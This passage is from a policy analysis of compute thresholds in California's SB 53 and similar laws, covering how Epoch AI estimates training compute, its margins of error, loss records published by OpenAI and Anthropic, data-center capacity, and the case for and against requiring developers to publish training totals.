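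The only available figure for Ergo is its parameter count. Its pre-training would have needed nearly 20 times as many tokens as Kimi K2's to pass 10^26 operations, which seems unlikely. However, Amazon has far more computing power than Moonshot and hasn't given outsiders a training figure to check.

The rule of thumb leaves out several things besides reinforcement learning:

- **Synthetic data.** The formula does not include the operations an older model uses to write training text.
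- **Long documents.** A transformer compares each token with the others in its context, and this work grows with the length of the text. The rule ignores it.
- **Images.** Large 4 has a separate component for images with 1.6 billion parameters, about 3% of the size of its active part.
- **Failed runs and experiments.** The formula describes one successful run.

Token counts also need care because developers split text differently. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on another Korean model, gives 12.5 trillion training tokens by the developer's own method and more than 15 trillion by any of the other methods it compares. The developer's own count is the right one for the formula because it is the number of tokens the model processed, but using it to compare how much text two models had seen would give a result that is off by at least a fifth.

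### Whether the laws explain the figures

Every model in the table of estimates is well below the legal threshold. Moonshot published Kimi K2's parameter count and number of training tokens in July 2025, before California passed SB 53. The smallest models have the most complete figures, whereas we would expect the opposite if the state laws were prompting disclosure.

Other motives fit these disclosures better. Mistral mentions its chips in a passage about European independence in AI, where the size and location of the cluster are part of the sales pitch. The Korean and Japanese figures appear in technical reports written for other researchers, and the LLM-jp developers also posted their complete training configurations.

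Mistral's most unusual disclosure also came before the law. In July 2025, as the programmer Simon Willison described at the time, the company reported that its model Large 2 had an environmental footprint of 20,400 tonnes of CO2 equivalent and 281,000 cubic meters of water. These figures combine training with 18 months of use, so they don't measure training scale. Mistral's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* adds that they include emissions from manufacturing servers. To estimate training energy, a reader would have to subtract the emissions from use and manufacturing, then guess how clean the electricity was.

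European law may have more influence on such figures than American state law. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their energy use in detail, according to The Decoder, a technology news site, though documenting a figure does not mean publishing it. Mistral's legal site offers a documentation file for Large 3, the predecessor of Large 4, and classifies Large 3 as a "General Purpose AI Model". If Mistral placed Large 4 in the EU's stricter category, for models with systemic risk, that would hint that it had passed 10^25 operations, as the estimate above suggests.

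### What a smaller frontier developer owes

A frontier developer with $500 million in revenue or less needs to include only the seven basic items in its transparency report. Releasing the weights of a model above the threshold triggers this duty, because SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software."

If the law did cover K3.1 Pro, Moonshot would have little to add to what it has published beyond a list of languages and a contact address. Its launch post gives the release date and presents the model as a tool for coding, 3D modeling and financial research. The Hugging Face page, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, shows that the model takes images and text and produces text. It also names a license, which is where restrictions on use would normally appear. None of this would help anyone estimate compute. The parameter count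 does help, but it is not among the seven items.

SB 53 applies regardless of where a developer is based, so it could cover a company in Beijing, although California would struggle to enforce it there. Moonshot may also soon outgrow the lighter duties. 虎嗅, citing Bloomberg, reports that Moonshot told investors its annualized revenue had passed $1 billion by August 2026, up from $300 million in June. Annualized revenue is a recent month's income multiplied by twelve, while the law's threshold is based on actual revenue in the previous calendar year. At the August rate, Moonshot would bring in about $417 million from August to December, so it would need another $83 million from January to July to pass $500 million for 2026. If it did, and had trained a frontier model, it would count as a large developer from 1 January 2027 and would have to produce a framework and risk summaries.

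The lighter rules are less clear about updates, because a smaller developer has no framework explaining when a modified model needs a new report. Mistral's Large 4 illustrates the problem, though it is probably too small for the law to cover. Between the preview and the release of the weights, extra reinforcement learning raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, from 28% to 41%. A smaller frontier developer in the same position could treat the two versions as one model with one report or as two models with a report each, and readers would have no published standard for judging that choice.

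The legislature knowingly left some models out. It found that the law should avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" but also that their models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. A model's compute is a weaker guide to its abilities than the division between frontier and smaller companies implies. In Amazon's tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 77.9% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, while GPT-6 Astra solved 71.2%.

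### Building on another developer's weights

When a company keeps training its own model, SB 53 clearly makes it responsible for all the training compute. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by continuing to train K2 jointly on text and images, using about 15 trillion tokens according to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026). If those tokens were in addition to K2's 15.5 trillion, the total is about 5.9×10^24 operations, all of which are Moonshot's responsibility.

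When a model's weights are open, a different company can do the later training, and the statute can be read two ways on whether that company must count the original developer's operations. In AGORA's copy of the statute, a model's compute includes "the original training run" and any later modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model," with no requirement that the same company did both. On one reading, then, the second company must count the first company's operations. If it added 10^24 operations to a model trained with 2×10^26, the result would be a frontier model with a total of 2.01×10^26, and the company would have to publish a transparency report when it released the model.

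The other reading starts from the definition of a frontier developer, which is based on how much computing power "the person has used, or intends to use" to train the model. The second company in the example used 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold, so under this reading it has none of a frontier developer's obligations, even if its product is technically a frontier model.

The second reading fits the words better, since a company that downloads a model has not used the computing power that produced it. The first reading would also have odd results for companies that customize a model. Mistral quotes the consulting firm Booz Allen, which tested Large 4 on source-code security, as valuing Mistral's support for customization. Large 4 was trained with well under 10^26 operations, but if it had been above that threshold, the first reading would make Booz Allen a frontier developer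 as soon as it fine-tuned the model. Because its revenue is far above $500 million, Booz Allen would also have to write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

Under the second reading, some models could exceed the threshold without anyone having to publish a report on them. For example, one company could train a model with 9×10^25 operations and release the weights, and another could train it further with 2×10^25. The resulting model took 1.1×10^26 operations, more than the threshold, but neither company used enough to be a frontier developer. New York's definitions are almost identical, so the same question will probably arise there.

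The first reading would be hard to apply because neither law makes public how many operations the original developer used in training. A company that fine-tunes an open model can count its own operations, but it needs the original developer's total to know whether the sum passes 10^26. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, it would have to start from an estimate like the one above.

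## Epoch AI's estimates for models with no published compute figure

Outsiders who need such a starting figure usually get it from Epoch AI, which runs the largest public database of AI models. The database covered more than 3,700 models on 24 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. When a developer publishes its training compute, Epoch AI records that figure. Otherwise it estimates the compute if it can find information to base an estimate on.

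### How Epoch AI makes an estimate

Epoch AI mainly uses the two methods described in the first section, one based on chips and training time and the other on parameters and training tokens. A single sentence from the developer can be enough for the chip method. In 2020, OpenAI wrote that it had trained an image model, ImageGPT, for roughly 2,500 V100-days, the work of 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips in one day. Epoch AI multiplied that by the chip's peak of 1.25×10^14 operations per second, an assumed 30% of peak, and the 86,400 seconds in a day to get 8.1×10^21 operations.

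Epoch AI also had to guess the number format, because chips run faster on less precise numbers. It assumed 16-bit numbers, which a large company would probably have used in 2020. A missing detail like this can matter more than the share of peak speed. MedBERT's developers trained the medical language model for a week on one V100, but they didn't report the number format or whether they used the chip's specialized circuits. Epoch AI says these missing details could change the total by a factor of four.

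Neither method works for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, because OpenAI and Anthropic have published none of the inputs. For models like these, Epoch AI can estimate training compute from benchmark scores. For each of many benchmarks, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against training compute, using models whose compute is known, such as Meta's Llama 3 family. It then uses the curve to find how much compute would normally produce the score of the model being estimated. It checks the fit against scores it held out and takes account of anything known about the developer's computing resources.

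This method overestimates the compute of any developer that trains more efficiently than its rivals, and the error could be large. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public recipes and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. If those gains multiply, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 44 over the period, or nearly half each year. An estimate based on two-year-old models would then be about 3.5 times too high. Their largest runs used only 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the legal threshold, so the rate at the frontier may differ.

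Epoch AI reduces the error by fitting the curves to models of similar efficiency. To estimate compute for leading models from 2024, it used only models at least as efficient as Llama 3. But efficiency is hard to judge without knowing the compute, and as fewer developers publish their totals, the models with known compute get older. Epoch AI also advises researchers to leave these estimates out of any study of how scores rise with compute, since it derived the compute from the scores. The estimates therefore can't be used to separate progress due to scale from progress due to better methods.

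Epoch AI records costs in its database, but its documentation doesn't list a method for estimating compute from a reported cost. An outsider would first have to convert the cost to chip-hours.

### How far off an estimate can be

Epoch AI grades its estimates Confident, Likely or Speculative. Its *Changelog* records the revision that defined each grade as a 90% range. Even if Epoch AI has judged the uncertainty correctly, the true value should fall outside the range for one in ten estimates. The table applies each grade's range to 5×10^26 operations, Epoch AI's figure for xAI's Grok 4.

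| Grade | Typical case | 90% range | Range around 5×10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | The developer reported the compute or almost every input | Factor of 3 either way | 1.7×10^26 to 1.5×10^27 |
| Likely | An important detail, such as the number format, is missing | Factor of 10 | 5×10^25 to 5×10^27 |
| Speculative | Chips and training time are themselves guesses | Factor of 31 | 1.6×10^25 to 1.6×10^28 |

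The whole range lies above the legal threshold of 10^26 only at the Confident grade. The share of peak speed adds less uncertainty than the number of chips or the length of the run. With 200,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's H100, xAI could have performed 5×10^26 operations in 96 days at 30% of peak or in 58 days at 50%, a difference well within a factor of 3. The range is much wider for an outsider who doesn't know whether the cluster had 100,000 chips or 400,000, or whether the run took two months or six.

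A model gets one grade for its compute, parameters and amount of data together, and the least certain of the three determines the grade. A model whose developer published an exact compute figure but gave only a vague idea of how much data it used could therefore get a low grade.

GPT-4 is Epoch AI's own example of a Speculative estimate, which it pieced together from secondhand reports about the chips and training time. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each GPT model before GPT-5 had been roughly 100 times larger than the last, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pre-training to continue the pattern. That implies about 10^25 for GPT-4. A Speculative range around 10^25 runs from 3×10^23 to 3×10^26, so even a model whose best estimate is a tenth of the 10^26 threshold could be over it.

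According to Transformer, GPT-5 also broke the pattern, so outsiders can no longer guess a model's size from its place in a series. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI was disappointed with GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI considered worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

### The 2026 models

Epoch AI's database had more than 3,200 models in July 2026, about 500 more than four months earlier. The added models could be from any year, and *AI scaling* doesn't give a separate total for models released in 2026 or a count of those with no compute estimate. Epoch AI offers the whole database as a spreadsheet, so anyone can count the models with no estimate. The last published comparison is from mid-2025, when Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* mentioned more than 900 notable models and 400 compute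 estimates, which means more than half of the notable models had no estimate.

Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 operations. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027, counting only models whose compute it can estimate. It warns that the count will fall short of the true total as the threshold drops further behind the frontier, because smaller models are less likely to be notable or well documented.

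### What the state laws add

If developers said which of their models the state laws covered, readers would have a lower bound of 10^26 training operations for each. But the laws require the same documents for a model trained with 2×10^26 operations as for one trained with 5×10^27, which is 25 times as much compute.

How useful this lower bound is depends on how uncertain the estimate already was. The table shows three Speculative estimates before and after the reader learns that the law covers the model.

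| Best estimate | 90% range | Range if the law covers the model |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 3.2×10^24 to 3.1×10^27 | 10^26 to 3.1×10^27 |
| 5×10^26 | 1.6×10^25 to 1.6×10^28 | 10^26 to 1.6×10^28 |
| 5×10^27 | 1.6×10^26 to 1.6×10^29 | Unchanged |

The bound removes the lower half of the range for a model close to the threshold, but none of the range for the largest models, which regulators worry about most.

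A series of these bounds doesn't show growth either. Suppose one developer releases three models in a year, trained with 2×10^26, 10^27 and 5×10^27 operations, while a competitor releases three trained with 2×10^26 each. Both publish three transparency reports, and readers learn only that each model took more than 10^26 operations. They can't tell that the first developer's training runs grew 25-fold while the competitor's stayed the same size.

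The bound also gets weaker every year. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models grows fivefold a year, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. The table starts from Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, and projects the largest training run forward at those rates.

| Date | At 4× a year | At 5× a year | At 6× a year | 5× figure divided by 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
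| July 2025 (Grok 4) | 5×10^26 | 5×10^26 | 5×10^26 | 5 |
| January 2026 (SB 53 in force) | 1.0×10^27 | 1.1×10^27 | 1.2×10^27 | 11 |
| January 2027 (RAISE Act in force) | 4.0×10^27 | 5.6×10^27 | 7.3×10^27 | 56 |
| January 2028 | 1.6×10^28 | 2.8×10^28 | 4.4×10^28 | 280 |

If this trend continues, by the time New York's law takes effect, "more than 10^26" will cover models ranging from the largest in the world to those trained with roughly a fiftieth as much compute.

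The trend may not have held. In July 2026, a year after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still described it as the largest known run, although fivefold annual growth would have put the largest run at 2.5×10^27 by then. Perhaps developers stopped scaling up for a while, or perhaps they trained larger models whose compute Epoch AI couldn't estimate. A fivefold average since 2020 is compatible with either. Transparency reports don't show which happened, because developers would have published one for each new model in both cases.

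Readers often can't infer even a lower bound from a published card, because the card doesn't prove that the law covers the model. For example, OpenAI released a long technical report on GPT-4 in 2023, though training that model probably took about a tenth of the law's threshold of 10^26 operations.

If developers marked which of their models the laws cover, outsiders could at least count them and use the count to check forecasts, which vary widely. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median of 81 released models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 45 to 148. The count would also include the less prominent models that Epoch AI expects to miss.

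### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI voluntarily published a record of its models' pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). The record is more revealing than any document OpenAI has produced under SB 53. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to use loss as a shared measure of progress and as a basis for safety standards. He acknowledged that the record gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

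Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers give the model the first three words and record the probability it assigns to "chocolate". They do the same for every token in the test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results to get the loss, also called log-perplexity. A model that always assigned the correct token a 50% probability would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always assigned it 60% would have a loss of 0.51.

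OpenAI tested 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5, on the same held-out sample of its own code. METR analyzed the results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and a third colleague, 2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model assigned to the correct token had been rising by about 2% a year and is now rising by about 17%.

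The record lets outsiders compare OpenAI base models on the same test, which no system card does. It doesn't give any model's compute, and loss isn't one of the training-scale figures in the first section. Raschka writes that he would "still love to see the same plot with training FLOPs on the x-axis." That plot would show whether a lower loss came from a bigger run or a more efficient one.

Without a published compute figure, models with equal loss may have had very different training runs. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, 2026) points out that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar perplexity scores. GPT-4.5 was an unusually large model, and GPT-5.5 came later, so OpenAI might have matched it with better data and much less compute. The record is equally consistent with two runs of the same size.

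Loss also differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so loss alone would suggest that OpenAI's training runs had hardly grown in that time. But thezvi attributes nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't measure. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts the compute used for reinforcement learning toward its threshold, so even a perfect conversion from loss to compute would give only part of the total that the law counts.

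The reason for the recent acceleration is also disputed. Steady growth in compute alone would normally reduce loss by less each year, so something else must have changed. gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem around March 2026 with a model code-named Spud and quickly ran several larger training runs on computing power it already had. gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

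If gw is right, the models released since March took both more compute and better methods. A remark like Brockman's gives a rough date for a change in OpenAI's training, but outsiders can't calculate the number of training operations from it. Patel and Han's results suggest that better data alone could also explain part of the drop.

The measurements are open to question. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the record may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits its test sample is small. thezvi thinks an artifact is unlikely.

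On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded by publishing the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The curve runs from Claude 1 to Anthropic's latest internal models, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. The curves therefore don't show whether Anthropic's best model is larger than OpenAI's, or even whether it predicts text better.

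Kaplan also argues that a limit on loss would be incomplete because it would not cover reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, he worries that such a limit would push developers to use more reinforcement learning. If that happened, a growing share of the compute that the laws count for each model would come from a stage of training that the loss curve leaves out.

### Data centers and company accounts

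Facts about data centers and spending give a rough upper limit on training compute, because a developer can't use more computing power than it has or can rent. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million, according to Epoch AI. It belongs to SpaceXAI, as xAI is called since becoming part of SpaceX. Epoch AI converted OpenAI's disclosed power capacity to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which covers five leading developers, puts Google DeepMind between 1 million and 2.5 million.

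Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document that US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public, is dated 26 October. It gives $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expenses for the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts compute spending for the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion.

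Anthropic will pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use computing power at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, according to the blog anintent, which cites CNBC. The figure comes from SpaceX's prospectus.

The table converts each figure into operations by assuming that all of it went into one training run at 30% of peak speed. The capacity rows and the lease also assume a 100-day run. To convert dollar amounts, the table uses the first section's H100 rental price of $1.80 an hour.

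| Published figure | What it covers | Operations if all of it went into one run |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, 1.5 million H100-equivalents | One data center, all uses | 3.9×10^27 |
| OpenAI, about 1.7 million | Whole company | 4.4×10^27 |
| Google DeepMind, 1 to 2.5 million | Whole company | 2.6×10^27 to 6.5×10^27 |
| Anthropic, nearly $10 billion in a quarter | Whole company | 6×10^27 |
| Anthropic's lease, $1.25 billion a month | One data center, all uses | 2.5×10^27 |

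The results are all between 25 and 65 times the legal threshold. The trend table above puts the largest run in January 2027 at 5.6×10^27 operations. SpaceXAI could complete that run in 144 days at 30% of peak performance, but it would need all of Colossus 2.

A training run uses only part of a company's computing power, because the same chips also serve customers and run experiments. If OpenAI devoted a tenth of its capacity to one model for 100 days, the total would be 4.4×10^26 operations, and with half its capacity it would be 2.2×10^27. The published figures don't show which share is closer to the one used, so they can't narrow the estimate for a model like GPT-6 Astra much further than the legal bound does. A developer could also exceed these limits by training for longer or spreading a run across several sites.

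Capacity figures are better evidence of growth. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power in a single data center has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in August 2024. That is about 3.3-fold a year, compared with fivefold for training compute. A 1.5-fold annual increase in the length of training runs, the rate given in the first section, would make up the difference, but developers can't extend runs indefinitely and still release new models every few months.

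Spending is harder to convert into operations than chip counts are, because prices change. The table uses a 2024 price, and Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has since grown by 49% a year. If rental prices have fallen to match, Anthropic's spending for the quarter would buy about 1.3×10^28 operations, more than twice the figure in the table.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an amended Anthropic filing lists $895.4 billion in compute commitments. These are promises to pay for future computing power, so they reflect Anthropic's plans more than any existing model. Rijo attributes the third-quarter loss to $5 billion of short-term compute. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue growth also slowed. Anthropic may have needed the extra capacity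 for a large training run or to serve its customers.

Spending totals give outsiders a growth rate, which the transparency reports don't. You calculates that Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023, while OpenAI's has grown threefold. Some of the added spending goes to answering customers' questions. Epoch AI has separated research and development from other computing at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, partly from press reports, but research and development includes experiments and abandoned runs. At the rental price above, a company that spent $3 billion on it could have trained one model with 1.8×10^27 operations, or eighteen models with 10^26 each.

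## California's review of the 10^26 threshold

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and to tell the Legislature whether to change them. The department must consider, among other factors, whether anyone besides the developer can check that the law covers a model. That is hard when the developer publishes no compute figure, as Epoch AI's wide margins of error show.

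### What the department can recommend

According to the law's text, which the California Department of Technology reproduces on its review page, "frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced ones.

To keep the first definition at the frontier, the department needs to know how large the largest training runs are. When xAI released Grok 4, the threshold was about a fifth of the largest known run. If training compute has grown fivefold a year since then, lawmakers would have to raise the threshold to 1.1×10^27 in January 2027 to keep it at that ratio. If Grok 4 is still the largest run, they could leave it at 10^26. SB 53 doesn't require developers to give the department the figures that would show how large the largest run is.

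The department can only advise. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust the definitions, but the Legislature replaced that power with the yearly report, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that legislatures often write a general definition and let an agency set and update a more technical one. California instead put the number in the statute, so changing it takes a new law.

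In comments titled *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) had warned that any compute threshold would become obsolete. They noted that the final version of SB 1047 had no way to update its thresholds except to adjust for inflation. They recommended regular reviews, a stated purpose for each definition, fixed criteria and public input, all of which SB 53 includes. They also wanted someone to be able to make quick updates between reviews, which SB 53 doesn't provide for.

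### The public comments

The department accepted comments that it received through an online form before 1 June 2026. The form covered each of the three definitions and left room for other remarks. The department said it might make all the responses public, along with the senders' names, and asked people not to include confidential or proprietary information. A developer that considers its training compute a trade secret therefore couldn't report it on the form.

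By early December 2026, neither the responses nor the report appeared to be public. In August, California's register of reports to the Legislature listed the first report as due on 1 January 2027, with no filing date, and showed yearly deadlines through 2039. The register has a space for a link to each report.

### How a compute threshold does on the state's tests

The department must consider public input, federal and international thresholds, how early a developer can tell whether the law will cover it, how simple that is to work out, and whether others can verify the answer.

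A compute threshold can be applied early because developers can estimate the total before training starts, including any planned reinforcement learning. The revenue test is harder to apply early because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A company that starts a training run in October may not know until January whether it will be a large frontier developer when it releases the model.

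The compute test is also fairly simple. Arnold and Bernardo argue that most developers will know whether they exceed the threshold, because developers' compute usually differs by orders of magnitude. They concede that it is still unsettled who should measure compute and how. The test is harder to apply near the threshold, where a choice about synthetic data can determine whether a developer exceeds it. As frontier training runs grow, the companies near 10^26 will increasingly be mid-sized developers with fewer lawyers and engineers to work through those choices.

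The threshold does badly on external verifiability. When Epoch AI has to guess a model's chips and training time, its 90% range lies entirely above the threshold only if its best estimate is above about 3.1×10^27, and entirely below it only if the best estimate is below about 3.2×10^24. Between those values, which are almost a thousandfold apart, an outsider can't be confident whether the law covers the model. In October, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had to rely on outside analysts' estimates to say that only a few models exceeded the threshold.

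If developers published their totals, Epoch AI's margin would shrink to a factor of 3, and only models with reported totals between about 3.3×10^25 and 3×10^26 would remain in doubt. This wouldn't require changing the definition.

The department could instead recommend a different kind of threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes four kinds and gives an example of each from another field. The last two columns of the table apply California's tests to each kind.

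| Threshold based on | Example from another field | Can the developer tell before training? | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, such as its revenue or staff | Partial exemption from US injury-recording rules for businesses with up to 10 employees | Usually | Often for listed companies, rarely for private ones |
| The cost of the model, including compute | US air-pollution permits for sites emitting 100 or 250 tons a year | Yes | Only if the developer publishes the figure |
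| The model's abilities, such as test scores | Limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products | No | Yes, once they can use the model |
| The model's impact, such as its number of users | Stricter EU rules for platforms with 45 million monthly users | No | Only with usage data |

None of the four is best on both tests. A capability threshold would let any researcher with access to a released model check the developer's claim, but the developer wouldn't know whether the law applied until it had trained and tested the model. Outsiders also couldn't check models that a company uses only in-house. Arnold and Bernardo recommend using compute as the initial filter and adding a capability test, which is closer to the actual risk. Outsiders could check the capability test for models above the compute threshold, but they would have to trust the developer about any model it said was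 below it.

### Thresholds in other laws and proposals

The department must align its recommendations with any definition in federal law or regulation, if that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. No federal statute yet defines a frontier model, so the closest comparisons are a revoked order, the EU's law and proposals.

| Rule | Threshold | Status | Compute information for a regulator | Compute information for the public |
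|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | In force | Notification, with training details on request | No figure required |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Revoked January 2025 | Reports on training runs and large clusters | None required |
| SB 53 | 10^26 operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | In force | None required | None required |
| Anthropic's proposal | 10^25 operations, plus a test of AI revenue or research spending | Proposed June 2026 | No figure listed | Names of covered models |

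The EU threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that a developer can rebut it by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Annex XI of the AI Act includes training compute in the documentation that developers must give the EU's AI Office on request, so a regulator can obtain the number without the public seeing it. Article 52 requires the European Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk. A model's presence on the list suggests that its training used more than 10^25 operations but doesn't prove it, because the Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

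The Commission can change the EU threshold itself, but the act has no formula for doing so. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically, which would bring the EU into line with California.

The 2023 executive order covered developers and companies that rented out computing clusters, if the clusters could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. Such a cluster can perform about 2.6×10^26 operations in 100 days, so the reports could have told the government roughly how large a model some developers were able to train. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before xAI released Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI placed above 10^26. Most of Grok 3's training must have happened while the order was in force, so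 the government may have received a report on it, but the order didn't require anyone to publish one.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), a policy proposal, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It could cover smaller models than SB 53 does but fewer companies. For example, a start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $300 million training run above 10^26 operations would not be covered unless its other research brought its annual AI research and development spending above $1 billion.

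The proposed financial tests would also be harder to check than SB 53's. A listed company publishes its total revenue, but a company like Google would have to decide how much of its advertising income counts as coming from AI. Anthropic proposes requiring each developer to name the models its safety framework covers, which California doesn't do. It doesn't propose making developers publish their compute, and it would bar outside evaluators from disclosing proprietary details such as "model architecture, cost, or size".

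Proposals in Congress also differ. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft, uses California's 10^26 threshold but adds a revenue threshold for all frontier developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If it became law, aligning with it could mean exempting smaller companies that California now requires to produce a basic transparency report. The draft also includes a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, which could leave California with few rules to align. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), another House bill, defines "AI-related development expenditures", which include spending on training, security and evaluation.

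A Michigan bill would cover any organization that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, regardless of compute, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. The think tank warns that if five or ten more states write their own definitions, developers will struggle to comply with all of them. This is a reason for the department to keep the 10^26 threshold even if it thinks another would be better.

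### The case for publishing compute

Supporters of publishing training totals can cite SB 53 itself, in which the Legislature told the department to aim for definitions that people other than the developer can verify. A threshold based on a secret number doesn't meet that aim. A published total would still be the developer's own figure, but it would be specific enough to contradict. An employee who had seen records showing 3×10^26 operations would know that a published figure of 9×10^25 was wrong.

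A duty to publish training compute would expose an underestimate only if it also applied below 10^26. Otherwise, a developer that wrongly estimated its model at 9×10^25 would think it didn't have to publish anything. The Legislature could avoid this by requiring developers to publish a compute figure for every model above 10^25 while keeping the other duties at 10^26.

Published figures would also show how quickly the threshold is going out of date. According to Maldonado, Epoch AI projects more than 200 notable models above 10^26 by 2030, up from about 30 at the start of 2027. A department with the actual totals could see whether the threshold still distinguished frontier models from others. Researchers could use the totals to separate the effects of scale from those of better methods.

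Publishing the compute figure would be a small burden for developers. A developer already has to know roughly how much compute it has used to decide whether SB 53 applies, and it could add the figure as one line in a report that may run to hundreds of pages. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* makes a similar argument about transparency in general. It argues that companies already produce much of the information for their own use, and that the industry's transparency practices are so undeveloped that openness could increase a lot before security, privacy or innovation suffered much.

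### The case against

Publishing training totals could help researchers but hurt the company that discloses them. Suppose two companies release equally capable models, one trained with 3×10^26 operations and the other with 10^27. The second company would learn from the published totals that its rival's method is more than three times as efficient, which would give it a reason to hire the rival's researchers to learn the method. Competitors could also use the total to work out other secrets. If they had already guessed that a model uses a trillion parameters for each token, they could infer from a total of 6×10^26 that it was trained on up to 100 trillion tokens. Supporters of disclosure can reply that OpenAI published its loss record even though it helps competitors, but OpenAI chose which measure to release and when, and a legal duty would remove that choice.

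Opponents also argue that compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal analysis of compute thresholds, warns that more efficient training may make the thresholds less relevant to regulators' goals. *Beyond Training* cites four ways, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, to reach frontier abilities below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using much more compute per answer. In its example, an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or combines many answers.

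Arnold and Bernardo think this criticism goes too far. If two models use the same amount of computing on each answer, the one with more training compute still tends to perform better, so the largest models remain the most likely to have new and dangerous abilities. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, also calls training compute a workable proxy but says lawmakers should replace it with a more flexible definition focused on capability. The criticism is mainly a reason to change the threshold. As long as the law uses compute to decide whom it covers, the public has a reason to want the number, even if it predicts danger poorly. A better objection is that publication would make a weak number look important. Journalists might rank models by it, and readers might assume that a smaller model was safer.

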